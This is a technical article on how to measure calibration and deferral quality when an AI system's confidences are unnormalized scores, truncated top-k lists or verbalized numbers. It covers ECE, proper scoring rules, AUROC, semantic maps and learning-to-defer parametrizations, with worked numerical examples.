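# Measuring calibration when an AI system's reported beliefs are unnormalized or approximate

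## Calibration, scoring rules and deferral

Calibration is the agreement between a reported probability and how often the event happens among cases given that probability. If a weather service gives a 30 percent chance of rain on a hundred days and it rains on about thirty of them, its forecasts are calibrated at that level. Much of the theory comes from meteorology. Machine learning researchers adopted it for classifiers, which choose a label for an input (benign or malignant, for example) and report a confidence in that label. They later applied it to language models, which produce text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

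A system's confidence matters most when the system can either act on its own answer or pass the case to a person. A clinic might let software clear the scans on which its confidence is above 0.95 and have a radiologist read the rest. How well this works depends on how accurate the confidence is. The usual ways of checking it assume that it is a fully computed probability between 0 and 1, and that the probabilities of all outcomes sum to one. Many AI systems instead report raw scores, the top few entries of a longer list, a number or phrase written as text, or the result of a computation stopped early. How such reports affect the usual checks depends on how those checks work for ordinary probabilities.

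### Expected calibration error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat Y$ is the system's answer, $Y$ the right answer and $\hat P$ the confidence. Of a hundred answers with confidence 0.8, eighty should be right. Nobody can check this directly from finite data, because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two cases share exactly the same value. So evaluators sort the cases into bins of similar confidence and compare, within each bin, the average confidence with the share of right answers.

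A reliability diagram plots these pairs, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal, an overconfident system's below it and an underconfident system's above it. Guo and colleagues drew the diagram for two image classifiers. The small network, a 1990s design, stayed close to the diagonal. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

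Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For $n$ cases in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| .$$

The result depends on the bins, and it can err in both directions. Wide bins hide error, because overconfidence in one part of a bin cancels underconfidence in another. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that the binned error of a model never exceeds its true calibration error, and constructed cases where the binned error is zero and the true one at least 0.49. The effect is not confined to contrived cases. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, fifteen bins put the error of their recalibrated classifier at about 0.02, and finer bins showed it to be at least twice that. (They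 used a root-mean-square version of the measure, and found the same with ECE.)

Narrow bins exaggerate miscalibration, because a bin with few cases can show a gap by chance alone. With one case per bin, a perfectly calibrated system that reports 0.7 shows a gap of 0.3 when it is right and 0.7 when it is wrong, or 0.42 on average. Nguyen and O'Connor (2015), in *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models*, call the choice of bin size a major unsolved issue. They recommend bins with equal numbers of cases over bins of equal width, because the confidences of language-processing models cluster near 0 and 1, which leaves the middle equal-width bins almost empty. Even a small change in the number of bins can matter, as *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) illustrates by plotting one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins.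 An ECE reported without its binning is therefore hard to interpret. Researchers have proposed alternatives, some easier to estimate from finite data and others tied to a decision-maker's losses. *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks* (2026) surveys them briefly.

### Scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns each forecast a penalty based on the report and the outcome, without sorting forecasts into bins. The evaluator averages the penalties, and a lower average is better. Write $c$ for the reported probability of an event and $y$ for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The Brier score is $(c-y)^2$. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so it is $-\log c$ if the event happened and $-\log(1-c)$ if it did not.

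A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who wants the lowest expected penalty can do no better than to report its true belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the aim to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the forecaster believes the event has probability $p$ and reports $c$, the expected penalty is

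$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2 .$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the report. The second is zero when $c=p$ and positive otherwise, so only reporting $p$ minimizes the expected penalty. Some plausible penalties lack this property. Under the absolute error $|c-y|$, a forecaster who believes 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1, and so has a reason to exaggerate.

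The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but it has no upper limit, so a report of zero probability for something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Evaluators avoid this by replacing zero with a small constant, and the choice of constant can decide the result. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) provides an example. Jev, a model that outputs the probability that retrieved text supports a claim, had a Brier score of 0.153, better than the 0.250 of a constant forecast of one half. Its logarithmic score was 1.133, far worse than the constant forecast's 0.693, but ten claims on which Jev was certain and wrong contributed 62 percent of it. Jev's output has two decimals, so a reported zero only means a value below 0.005. With 0.005 as the constant, the same predictions score 0.544.

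### Calibration and sharpness

The identity in the proof does a second job. Group the cases by the report $c$, and let $p_c$ be the share of each group in which the event happened. Put $p_c$ in the place of $p$, average over the groups, and the Brier score comes apart:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{E\bigl[(c-p_c)^2\bigr]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{E\bigl[p_c(1-p_c)\bigr]}_{\text{sharpness}} .$$

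The calibration term measures how far the reports are from the observed frequencies. The sharpness term, which Nguyen and O'Connor call refinement, is small when the reports sort the cases into groups where the event nearly always or nearly never happens. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends this split to every proper score. With binned data, the split holds only approximately unless the reports within each bin hardly vary. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), the sum of the terms was within 0.001 of the Brier score for confidence read from a model's internal activity, and differed from it by 0.003 to 0.006 for confidence that the model wrote out.

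Suppose system A reports a confidence of 0.9 on each of 100 cases and is right on 70. All its cases fall into one bin, so its ECE is $|0.7-0.9| = 0.20$. Its Brier score is $0.7 \times 0.1^2 + 0.3 \times 0.9^2 = 0.25$, of which 0.04 is calibration and 0.21 sharpness. System B gives the same answers but always reports 0.7. Its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.21, so it is better by both measures and perfectly calibrated. But neither system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Each system reports the same confidence for every case, so a threshold accepts all 100 cases or none, and a person with time to check 30 can't use the confidences to choose which 30.

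A standard warning in this literature is that a forecaster who always reports the same probability can be perfectly calibrated but uninformative. In Kumar and colleagues' version, a classifier reports 0.5 for "dog" on every picture in a collection that is half dogs and half cats. The warning also applies, in a milder form, to scoring rules. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 200 four-choice questions and treated a lower Brier score as better calibration. Its baseline, a guesser who reports 25 percent every time, is perfectly calibrated, so its entire score of 0.1875 comes from lack of sharpness. The two best models scored 0.103, and their advantage over the baseline comes from sharper forecasts, not better calibration. Five models scored worse than the baseline, but that alone does not prove they were poorly calibrated, since system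 B, which is perfectly calibrated and right on 70 percent of its cases, would also score worse, at 0.21.

Recalibration, which passes the reports through a function fitted on other data, can improve only the calibration term. According to *CalArena* (2026), such a function cannot improve sharpness, and it makes sharpness worse if it merges reports that carried different information. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made 554 decisions with an average confidence of 0.973 and an accuracy of 53 percent. Recalibration cut the ECE from 0.442 to 0.157 and the Brier score from 0.439 to 0.271, but its confidence scores still separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance.

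### Ranking and deferral

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures that ability. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means no separation. Systems A and B both get 0.5, since all their pairs are ties. Only the order of the confidences matters, so any strictly increasing rescaling leaves AUROC unchanged. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC to ECE and the Brier score because the confidences it compares have no trustworthy scale.

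Deferral means handing a case to a human instead of acting on the system's answer. The simplest policy defers every case in which the system's confidence falls below a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases the system handles alone, and retained risk is its error rate on those cases. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and if the confidences rank the answers well, it also lowers retained risk.

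Where the threshold should lie follows from the costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the system's answer is right, $w$ the cost of acting on a wrong answer and $a$ the smaller cost of asking a person, who for now never errs. Acting costs $(1-p)w$ on average and asking costs $a$. The system should act when

$$(1-p)\,w < a, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > 1 - \frac{a}{w} .$$

If an error is five times as bad as a question, the threshold is 0.8. The rule goes back to the engineer C. K. Chow, and Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) generalize it to any kind of loss in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*. They also cover the common case where the harms of errors and questions can't be compared on a single scale. One can then fix an acceptable retained risk and maximize coverage, or fix coverage and minimize the risk. They proved that both problems are also solved by a threshold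 on the expected loss of each case, with some ties broken at random.

A third system, C, also gives the same answers but reports 0.9 on fifty cases, getting 45 right, and 0.5 on the other fifty, getting 25 right. With a loss of 1 for each question and 5 for each error, the three systems compare as follows.

| System | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Coverage at threshold 0.8 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
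| A: always 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 100% | 150 |
| B: always 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0% | 100 |
| C: 0.9 or 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 50% | 75 |

System A acts on every case and makes thirty errors. B's calibration is useful because it correctly implies that always asking has a lower expected loss than always acting. Only C can tell which cases to handle and which to defer, and it keeps half of them with a retained risk of 10 percent.

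So a cost-based threshold requires both calibration and ranking, but it does not require calibration everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A report adds to the expected cost only when it falls on the wrong side of the threshold. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves that, for a system that shifts all its probabilities by the same amount, the expected cost grows with the size of the shift. In units of the error cost, the loss at threshold $t$ is $1-t$ for deferring a right answer and $t$ for acting on a wrong one. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) builds strictly proper scores as weighted averages of such losses over all thresholds, and equal weights give the Brier score. A deployment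 has only one threshold, or a few, so the system with the better Brier score may still be the worse choice for it.

The expert may also be wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the amended rule: defer when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of the query. If the expert is right with probability $h$ on a given case, the threshold drops from $1-a/w$ to $h-a/w$. With $h=0.95$ and the values of $a$ and $w$ above, that is 0.75. Even very low confidence is then not enough reason to defer, because a case that is hard for the system may also be hard for the expert.

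Even a well-calibrated model may have to withhold many correct answers to reach a low error rate if its confidence doesn't separate them well from wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, collected published AUROC values for factual questions and found most between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25 percent and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce the error rate among the answers it gave to 5 percent, the model had to withhold 52 percent of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still had to withhold about 28 percent, and this share fell below 5 percent only at AUROCs of 0.95 or higher.

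Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, measured the same effect on real answers, using seven open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and exam questions in English and 16 African languages. AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. If a model had to keep its error rate at or below its English level, it could answer only 7.6 percent of the African-language questions. Recalibration lowered the ECE but did not change that share, because it left the answers in the same order. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, proves in general that no order-preserving recalibration can remove ranking error. However, the AUROC gap almost vanished when Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions so that accuracy matched, so AUROC reflects the mix of questions as well as the model. He also chose the thresholds on the same answers that he scored. A working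 system would need to set its threshold on separate data, ideally with a certificate that bounds the error rate on the answers it keeps.

### What ECE takes for granted

The formula for ECE makes four assumptions. First, the system reports a single number for each case, which excludes systems that report a set of probability distributions (a credal set). Second, the number lies between 0 and 1. Third, it is the probability of a defined event, such as "this answer is right". Fourth, it comes from a finished computation, so running the system again under the same conditions would yield a report of the same kind.

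Raw scores have no fixed scale. A score of 6 stands for a probability of 0.6 if the scores of all outcomes add up to 10 and 0.06 if they add up to 100, so an evaluator who doesn't know that total, the normalizing constant, has no confidence to compare with accuracy. Truncating the list of answers changes the event. If the listed answers hold only half of the model's probability, rescaling them to sum to one turns a 0.3 into a 0.6, which is the model's probability for that answer given that the right answer is on the list. With early stopping, confidence depends on when the model stops, so a reasoning model has a separate ECE for every token budget $B$. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) defines this function as ECE($B$). Written confidence may be a phrase such as "fairly sure" or a refusal, and the evaluator must choose a number for it. For example, ffrench-Constant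 and colleagues counted every reply they could not parse as 25 percent confidence in a randomly picked answer.

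## Turning raw scores and truncated lists into probabilities

An evaluator who has only raw scores must convert them into probabilities before computing ECE, and the choice of conversion changes the result. Suppose a system gives the scores 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3 to three answers, exactly one of which is right. Read as it stands, the top score is a confidence of 0.70. Dividing it by the sum of the scores, 1.4, gives 0.50. The softmax function, which exponentiates every score before dividing by the total, gives

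$$\frac{e^{0.7}}{e^{0.7}+e^{0.4}+e^{0.3}} \approx 0.41 .$$

With a deferral threshold of 0.6, the system acts under the first reading and defers under the other two, although its scores and answer are the same. The choice of reading also changes measured calibration, and the best reading depends on how often the top answer is right.

| Reading of the top score | Confidence | Decision at 0.6 | Gap if right in 50% of such cases | Gap if right in 70% |
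|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.70 | act | 0.20 | 0 |
| Divided by the sum | 0.50 | defer | 0 | 0.20 |
| Softmax | 0.41 | defer | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Each reading suits a different kind of score. The raw reading makes sense if every score is already a probability, as when a model judges each option separately, though such judgments can add up to more than one. Division makes sense if the scores are proportional to probabilities. Softmax makes sense if they are logarithms of probabilities plus a shared constant, and most classifiers treat the outputs of their last layer this way. Multiplying all three scores by ten raises the softmax value from 0.41 to 0.94 but leaves the divided value at 0.50. Adding 1 to each original score lowers the divided value from 0.50 to 0.39 but leaves the softmax value at 0.41.

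Normalization can also change how cases rank by confidence. A second case with scores of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 has a lower top score than the first, but its confidence after normalization is 0.75, compared with 0.50 for the first. Because normalization divides each case's scores by their own total, it can raise or lower AUROC, unlike order-preserving recalibration. Some scoring rules work directly on raw scores. But a cost-based deferral threshold is a probability, so a system that uses one has to normalize its scores somehow.

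### Probability outside the answer options

A language model answering a four-choice question spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary, including words like "The" that could open a sentence. Suppose the letter A has a probability of 0.018 and the other three letters have 0.002 between them, so the covered mass is 0.02. The raw confidence in A, 0.018, is the probability that the model writes A next. The normalized confidence, 0.018/0.02 = 0.90, is the probability that it writes A given that it writes one of the four letters. Researchers use the name ECE whether they compute it from raw or normalized confidence.

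*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) computed ECE from both raw and normalized label probabilities for five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model was tested on five classification and reasoning tasks with five versions of each prompt, for a total of 125 combinations of 500 questions each. The two ECE values differed by 0.149 on average, and by more than 0.20 in 24 percent of the combinations. The largest difference occurred when Mistral-7B labeled the sentiment of sentences under a changed output format, where normalization cut ECE from 0.891 to 0.066. Since normalization can only raise a confidence, the model must usually have been right while giving its label very little raw probability.

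Part of the average difference came from the scoring code, which used one rule to find the model's answer and another to judge whether the model was right. With a single rule for both, the average difference was 0.114, and 18.4 percent of the combinations still differed by more than 0.20. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend the normalized form for comparisons between papers and between tasks with different numbers of options. When used for deferral, however, it hides cases like the one above, where a confidence of 0.90 is computed from only 2 percent of the model's probability. In such cases, the model may be about to write out reasoning before answering, and neither form measures the probability of the answer it would then reach.

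The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, lists four ways to handle this. An evaluator can leave the probability alone, divide its logarithm by the number of tokens, divide its logarithm by the number of characters, or divide the probability by the one the same phrase has without the question. The choice can change which answer ranks first. A one-token option with probability 0.10 ranks above a three-token option with probability 0.008 if the evaluator leaves the probabilities alone. Dividing by the number of tokens reverses the order, because 0.008 is 0.2³, which works out to 0.2 per token. The adjusted scores no longer have a meaningful sum, so an evaluator who wants a confidence has to normalize them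 again. *OLMES* chose among the rules by counting, for each dataset, how many of 15 models did best under each, which measures accuracy and gives little information about calibration.

A model may also put probability on a synonym of the right option, such as "bathtub" where the option says "bath". Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, raised the covered mass by listing the options in the prompt and adding as little as one worked example. Accuracy did not always rise with it, although many researchers had thought that competition between wordings made models look less accurate than they are. Covered mass therefore measures how much of the model's distribution the normalized confidence describes, and a high value is no evidence that the answer is right.

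### Lists that stop at the top k

Many commercial services reveal only the $k$ most likely tokens at each position, often 20 or fewer. If an answer isn't on the list, its probability is unknown but not necessarily zero. The numbers in the list determine how much an evaluator can infer about that probability.

If the service returns true probabilities (or their logarithms), the hidden mass is one minus the sum of the listed probabilities. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) shows that the hidden mass is also the largest possible difference in the probability that two complete distributions matching the list can give to the same event. A single absent token has a tighter limit, since it cannot be more likely than the last token on the list. If five listed tokens hold 0.90 and the last of them has 0.04, an absent token has a probability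 between 0 and 0.04.

If the service returns raw scores instead, the normalizing constant is hidden as well, and the limits can become too wide to be useful. Suppose the last listed token has a thousandth of the weight of the first, and the vocabulary contains another 100,000 tokens. If each of those has nearly the same weight as the last listed token, together they have about 100 times the weight of the first. They could also have almost no weight. From the list alone, the first token's probability could therefore be below 1 percent or close to 100 percent.

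Researchers handle the probability missing from a truncated list in different ways. *HALT* (2026), a method for detecting hallucinations, rescales the top 20 probabilities to sum to one, because they hold between 95 and 99.7 percent of the total in 12 language models. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025), which looks for errors in text that a model has transcribed from images, keeps the missing probability as one extra outcome. The two treatments can lead to different decisions. If the listed probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, and 0.2 is missing, rescaling raises the top answer's probability from 0.6 to 0.75, enough to pass a threshold of 0.7. It also lowers the entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, from 1.37 to 0.81 bits. The entropy of the full distribution is at least 1.37 bits, because splitting the extra outcome into its real parts cannot lower it.

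A third method gives absent answers the smallest probability on the list. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) did this for five OpenAI models that had to reply with one of six rating digits, some of which were occasionally missing from the top 20. Using practically zero instead barely changed the study's aggregate curves. The logarithmic score of a single case is far more sensitive to the fill-in value, as Jev's reported zeros showed.

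The figure of 95 percent or more in *HALT* is a share of the probability over the whole vocabulary. It doesn't imply high covered mass for the answers, because a list can hold 99 percent of that probability and still consist almost entirely of words that could open a sentence rather than answers.

### Dixon's semantic map

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) offers a procedure that handles both phrases and missing probability mass, with a bound on the error. Before looking at any test results, the evaluator declares a small set of states that matter for the decision. The evaluator then assigns each phrase to the state it expresses, or to a separate category if it expresses none of them. Dixon calls this assignment a semantic map.

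In Dixon's medical illustration, a model gives 0.45 to "urgent review", 0.15 to "immediate escalation", 0.25 to "routine follow-up", 0.10 to "insufficient information" and 0.05 to everything else. The first two phrases mean the same thing, so the state "urgent" has 0.60. The four named phrases have a total probability, or covered mass, of 0.95, and dividing by it gives "urgent" a normalized probability of 0.63. The evaluator records the missing 0.05 separately. A reworded prompt with the same information might split the 0.60 into 0.20 and 0.40, which would change the most likely phrase but not the most likely state. Finally, the evaluator recalibrates the normalized probabilities, because the probability that the model uses certain words need not equal the probability that the patient is an urgent case.

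The bound concerns the normalization step. Let $q_k$ be the model's true total probability for all phrases that express state $k$, and $\tilde q_k$ the total that the evaluator measured. They can differ because the evaluator left out or misassigned some phrases, or because the probabilities themselves are inexact. Let $e$ be the sum of both kinds of error over all states, $M$ and $\tilde M$ the true and measured covered mass, and $m$ a lower limit on $M$ that is larger than $e$. The normalized probabilities are $p_k = q_k/M$ and $\tilde p_k = \tilde q_k/\tilde M$, and the theorem states that

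$$\sum_k |\tilde p_k - p_k| \le \frac{2e}{m} .$$

The proof is short. By definition of $e$, the differences $|q_k-\tilde q_k|$ add up to at most $e$, and so $M$ and $\tilde M$ also differ by at most $e$. Now split the error in each normalized probability in two:

$$\frac{q_k}{M}-\frac{\tilde q_k}{\tilde M} = \frac{q_k-\tilde q_k}{M} + \tilde q_k\left(\frac{1}{M}-\frac{1}{\tilde M}\right).$$

Summed over the states, the first part is at most $e/M$. The $\tilde q_k$ in the second part sum to $\tilde M$, so that part equals $|\tilde M - M|/M$, which is also at most $e/M$. The total is therefore at most $2e/M$, which is at most $2e/m$ because $M \ge m$.

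A measurement error of 0.03 therefore allows a total error of 0.075 when the covered mass is at least 0.8, but 0.30 when the lower bound is only 0.2. Since both sets of probabilities sum to one, no single probability can be off by more than half the total error, or 0.0375 and 0.15 respectively. If the normalized confidence is 0.90 and the deferral threshold is 0.8, the model's true value is at least 0.86 in the first case, so the system can act, but it could be as low as 0.75 in the second, which is below the threshold. Dixon proves a similar bound for changes in the prompt, where low covered mass also magnifies small shifts.

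The theorem compares the measured probabilities with the model's own, so a model can satisfy it perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Part of $e$ is also hard to measure. Repeating a query shows how much the probabilities vary, but it doesn't reveal that a phrase has been assigned to the wrong state, because the same error occurs every time.

In the first of several experiments, Dixon compared phrase probabilities with confidence levels that the same model wrote as numbers. The model had to classify short market commentary, based on Federal Reserve data, as favoring risk, opposing it, mixed or unsure. Dixon checked the reference answers by hand against definitions fixed in advance. On 200 test records, the phrase probabilities matched the reference answer 88.5 percent of the time and the written ones 81.5 percent, a difference of 7 points with a 95 percent interval from 1 to 13. The phrase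 probabilities also had a Brier score lower by 0.144 and a logarithmic score lower by 0.788. These results cover one task with one set of definitions, and the reference answers are judgments about the text, not later market movements.

A second experiment used artificial cases for which the exact probabilities of three states were known. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, each received 520 cases five times, and 100 of the cases were used for the final test. After recalibration, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of difference that is zero for identical distributions) between estimated and exact probabilities was 0.039 for one model and 0.037 for the other. Error regions designed to contain the exact probabilities in 90 percent of cases did so in 94 percent for one model and 90 percent for the other.

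That result required recalibration. The correlation between the entropy of the phrase probabilities and the entropy of the exact probabilities was practically zero before recalibration and 0.74 afterwards. More sampling would not have helped much, since variation between repetitions accounted for less than 2 percent of the squared error. The experiment did not test the bound on free text, where it matters most because covered mass is often low. The models could reply only with one of three codes, and the missing mass never exceeded 0.0000002.

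Changing the order of the prompt affected the estimate more than changing its wording. Across 24 cases, the estimate stayed within a preset margin after paraphrasing 94 percent of the time for GPT-4.1-mini and always for GPT-4o-mini. Moving the evidence ahead of the definitions of the states, without changing the information, reduced these shares to 71 and 81 percent. Evaluators should therefore measure covered mass and calibration again whenever they change the prompt layout.

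### Estimating a human expert's accuracy

The choice of normalization also affects systems that choose between their own answer and a person's. In learning to defer, developers use cases an expert has already answered to train one network both to classify inputs and to decide when to pass them to the expert. The network has to estimate $h$, the probability that the expert is right on a given case.

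A widely used method, published by Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag in 2020, adds a "defer" output to the outputs for the classes and puts all of them through one softmax. Training rewards probability on the right class and, whenever the expert was right, also on "defer". For a given input, the rewards for the classes therefore have a total weight of 1, and the reward for "defer" has weight $h$. The softmax outputs must sum to one, so the best the network can do is to make them proportional to these weights. If $t$ is the defer output, this gives

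$$t = \frac{h}{1+h}, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad h = \frac{t}{1-t} .$$

A perfect expert corresponds to $t = 0.5$, but the softmax does not prevent $t$ from exceeding 0.5, and a value of 0.6 yields an expert accuracy of 1.5. The conversion also magnifies errors. If $t$ should be 0.45 and the network outputs 0.50, the estimate of $h$ rises from 0.82 to 1.

In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) simulated an expert on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The expert was right 75 percent of the time on five classes and guessed on the rest. The estimate exceeded one for 39.4 percent of the test images. After they clipped those values to one, the ECE was 7.58 percent. The defer output cannot replace the estimate, because it never exceeds one half in a perfectly trained network. Using it directly gave an ECE of 37 percent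 in a variant where the expert was always right on seven classes.

Clipping fails because it removes only the part of the error that falls outside the range from 0 to 1. An estimate of 1.5 for the expert's accuracy becomes 1, which would mean the expert is certain to be right, and the output doesn't show how far below 1 the true value lies. This may do little harm if asking the expert carries no penalty, since the system only needs to know whether the expert is more likely to be right than the model. If asking does carry a penalty, the system should defer only when its confidence is below $h - a/w$, where $h$ is the expert's accuracy, $a$ is the penalty for asking, and $w$ is the penalty for an error. Suppose the expert's true accuracy is 0.75 and $a$ is a fifth of $w$. The threshold should be 0.55, but the clipped estimate raises it to 0.80, so a system that is 70 percent sure of its own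 answer will defer when it should act.

Verma and Nalisnick replaced the shared softmax with separate yes-or-no estimates, one for each class and one for the expert (the one-vs-all approach). Each output $g$ goes through its own sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-g})$, so every estimate lies between 0 and 1. In the CIFAR-10 simulation, this lowered the ECE from 7.58 to 3.01 percent. On photographs of skin lesions, with a second network acting as the expert, the distance between the predicted and actual distributions of expert error fell from 26.7 to 8.0. However, the class probabilities no longer have to sum to one, so an evaluator can check the confidence in the top class but not the whole distribution.

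*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to symmetry rather than to softmax. It proves that any loss of this form that treats "defer" as just another class leads to an unbounded estimate, and that every bounded version is a modification of the unbounded one, as the clipped estimate is. The paper's alternative applies an ordinary softmax to the classes alone. For the expert, it divides the exponentiated defer score by the sum of all the exponentiated scores except that of the top class.

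Suppose the exponentiated scores are 5, 3 and 2 for three classes and 15 for "defer". The formulas then give very different accuracies for the same expert:

| Estimate | Calculation | Expert accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Defer output of the shared softmax | 15/25 | 0.60 |
| Shared softmax, solved for $h$ | 0.6/0.4 | 1.50 |
| The same, clipped | | 1.00 |
| One-vs-all | 15/(15 + 1) | 0.94 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 15/(15 + 3 + 2) | 0.75 |

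In practice each formula has its own training method, so the scores would differ as well. Cao and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-100, using a simulated expert who was right 75 percent of the time on sixty of the hundred classes. The ECE was 18.7 percent for the clipped softmax, 6.1 percent for one-vs-all and 5.6 percent for the asymmetric softmax. The clipped softmax also deferred to the expert far more often. It handled 60 percent of the images itself, compared with 80 percent for one-vs-all and 93 percent for the asymmetric softmax, yet its overall error rate was slightly higher. When the expert knew only twenty classes, all three ECEs were between 4.3 and 5.1 percent, so the damage from clipping depends heavily on how often the expert is right. With real human answers to noisy photographs, the ECEs were 22.9, 11.6 and 8.1 percent, in the same order.

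The shared total is a larger problem when there are several experts. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) shows that the estimate for expert $j$ becomes $t_j/(1-\sum_i t_i)$, which depends on the outputs for all the other experts. Suppose two experts have true accuracies of 0.80 and 0.60, so their correct outputs are 0.333 and 0.25. If the network outputs 0.30 for the second, the estimate for the first rises to 0.91, even though the first expert's accuracy and output are unchanged. One-vs-all estimates do not affect each other in this way.

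In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) separate the two tasks entirely. They use a softmax for the classes, which are mutually exclusive, and an independent sigmoid for each expert, since any number of experts can be right at once. They prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, this method recovers both the class probabilities and the experts' accuracies exactly. The asymmetric softmax also does this in theory, but its expert estimates still depend on the class scores, and errors in those estimates disturb the training of the classifier. On CIFAR-10 with simulated, largely redundant experts, increasing the number of experts from 8 to 32 reduced the classifier's accuracy from 83 to 68 percent with the asymmetric softmax and from 88 to 84 percent with the one-vs-all method. With the separated method,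 it stayed at 91 percent.

With real human labels, the advantage was much smaller. On one draw of 20 answers per image, the separated system was right on 96.2 percent of the images, one-vs-all on 96.0 percent and the asymmetric softmax on 95.3 percent. The main results measure accuracy, so they show that the separated system makes better decisions but not how well calibrated its estimates of the experts are.

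### What to report

An ECE based on raw scores or a truncated list can be interpreted only if the raw total, the covered mass and the normalization rule are also reported. The raw total shows how much the conversion changed the numbers. For estimates of an expert's accuracy, the equivalent is the share of values that exceeded one before clipping. Average covered mass is not enough, because it can be 0.95 even if the scored answers have no probability at all in 5 percent of cases. The rule should include any adjustment for length and the value given to absent answers. Karmakar and Chatterjee also suggest computing ECE under the other definition for at least part of the data, to show how much the result depends on the choice of definition.

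Low covered mass can also be reason enough to defer. Dixon proposes withholding the estimate when the error bound is too large for the decision at hand. For example, if the measurement error is 0.03, the covered mass must be at least 0.6 to keep every normalized probability within 0.05 of the model's true value. A system could pass every case below 0.6 to a person, regardless of its confidence.

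## Scoring rules and calibration tests that need no normalizing constant

An evaluator can also score raw numbers without first dividing them by their sum. Some scoring rules penalize a wrong total, others ignore it, and the ordinary logarithmic score rewards inflating it. The rules that ignore the total are useful for models whose normalizing constant would take too much computation. A calibration test for such models uses the same mathematics.

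### Reports that need not sum to one

Suppose a system attaches a non-negative number $r_k$ to each of several outcomes, exactly one of which will happen, and let $p_k$ be the true probabilities. The componentwise squared error treats each outcome as a separate yes-or-no event and adds up the Brier scores. By the identity used earlier for a single event, the expected penalty is

$$\sum_k p_k(1-p_k) + \sum_k (r_k-p_k)^2 .$$

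The second sum is zero only when every $r_k$ equals $p_k$, even if the system may report any non-negative numbers. The rule therefore penalizes a wrong total along with every other error.

The logarithmic score, $-\log r_y$ for the outcome $y$ that happened, fails this test. Multiplying all the numbers by ten lowers the penalty by 2.3 whatever happens, and multiplying them by ten again lowers it by another 2.3, so no report is best. Adding the total mass as a penalty repairs the rule:

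$$-\log r_y + \sum_k r_k .$$

The score's expected value is the sum over $k$ of $r_k - p_k\log r_k$. The derivative of each term with respect to $r_k$ is $1-p_k/r_k$, which is zero only at $r_k=p_k$.

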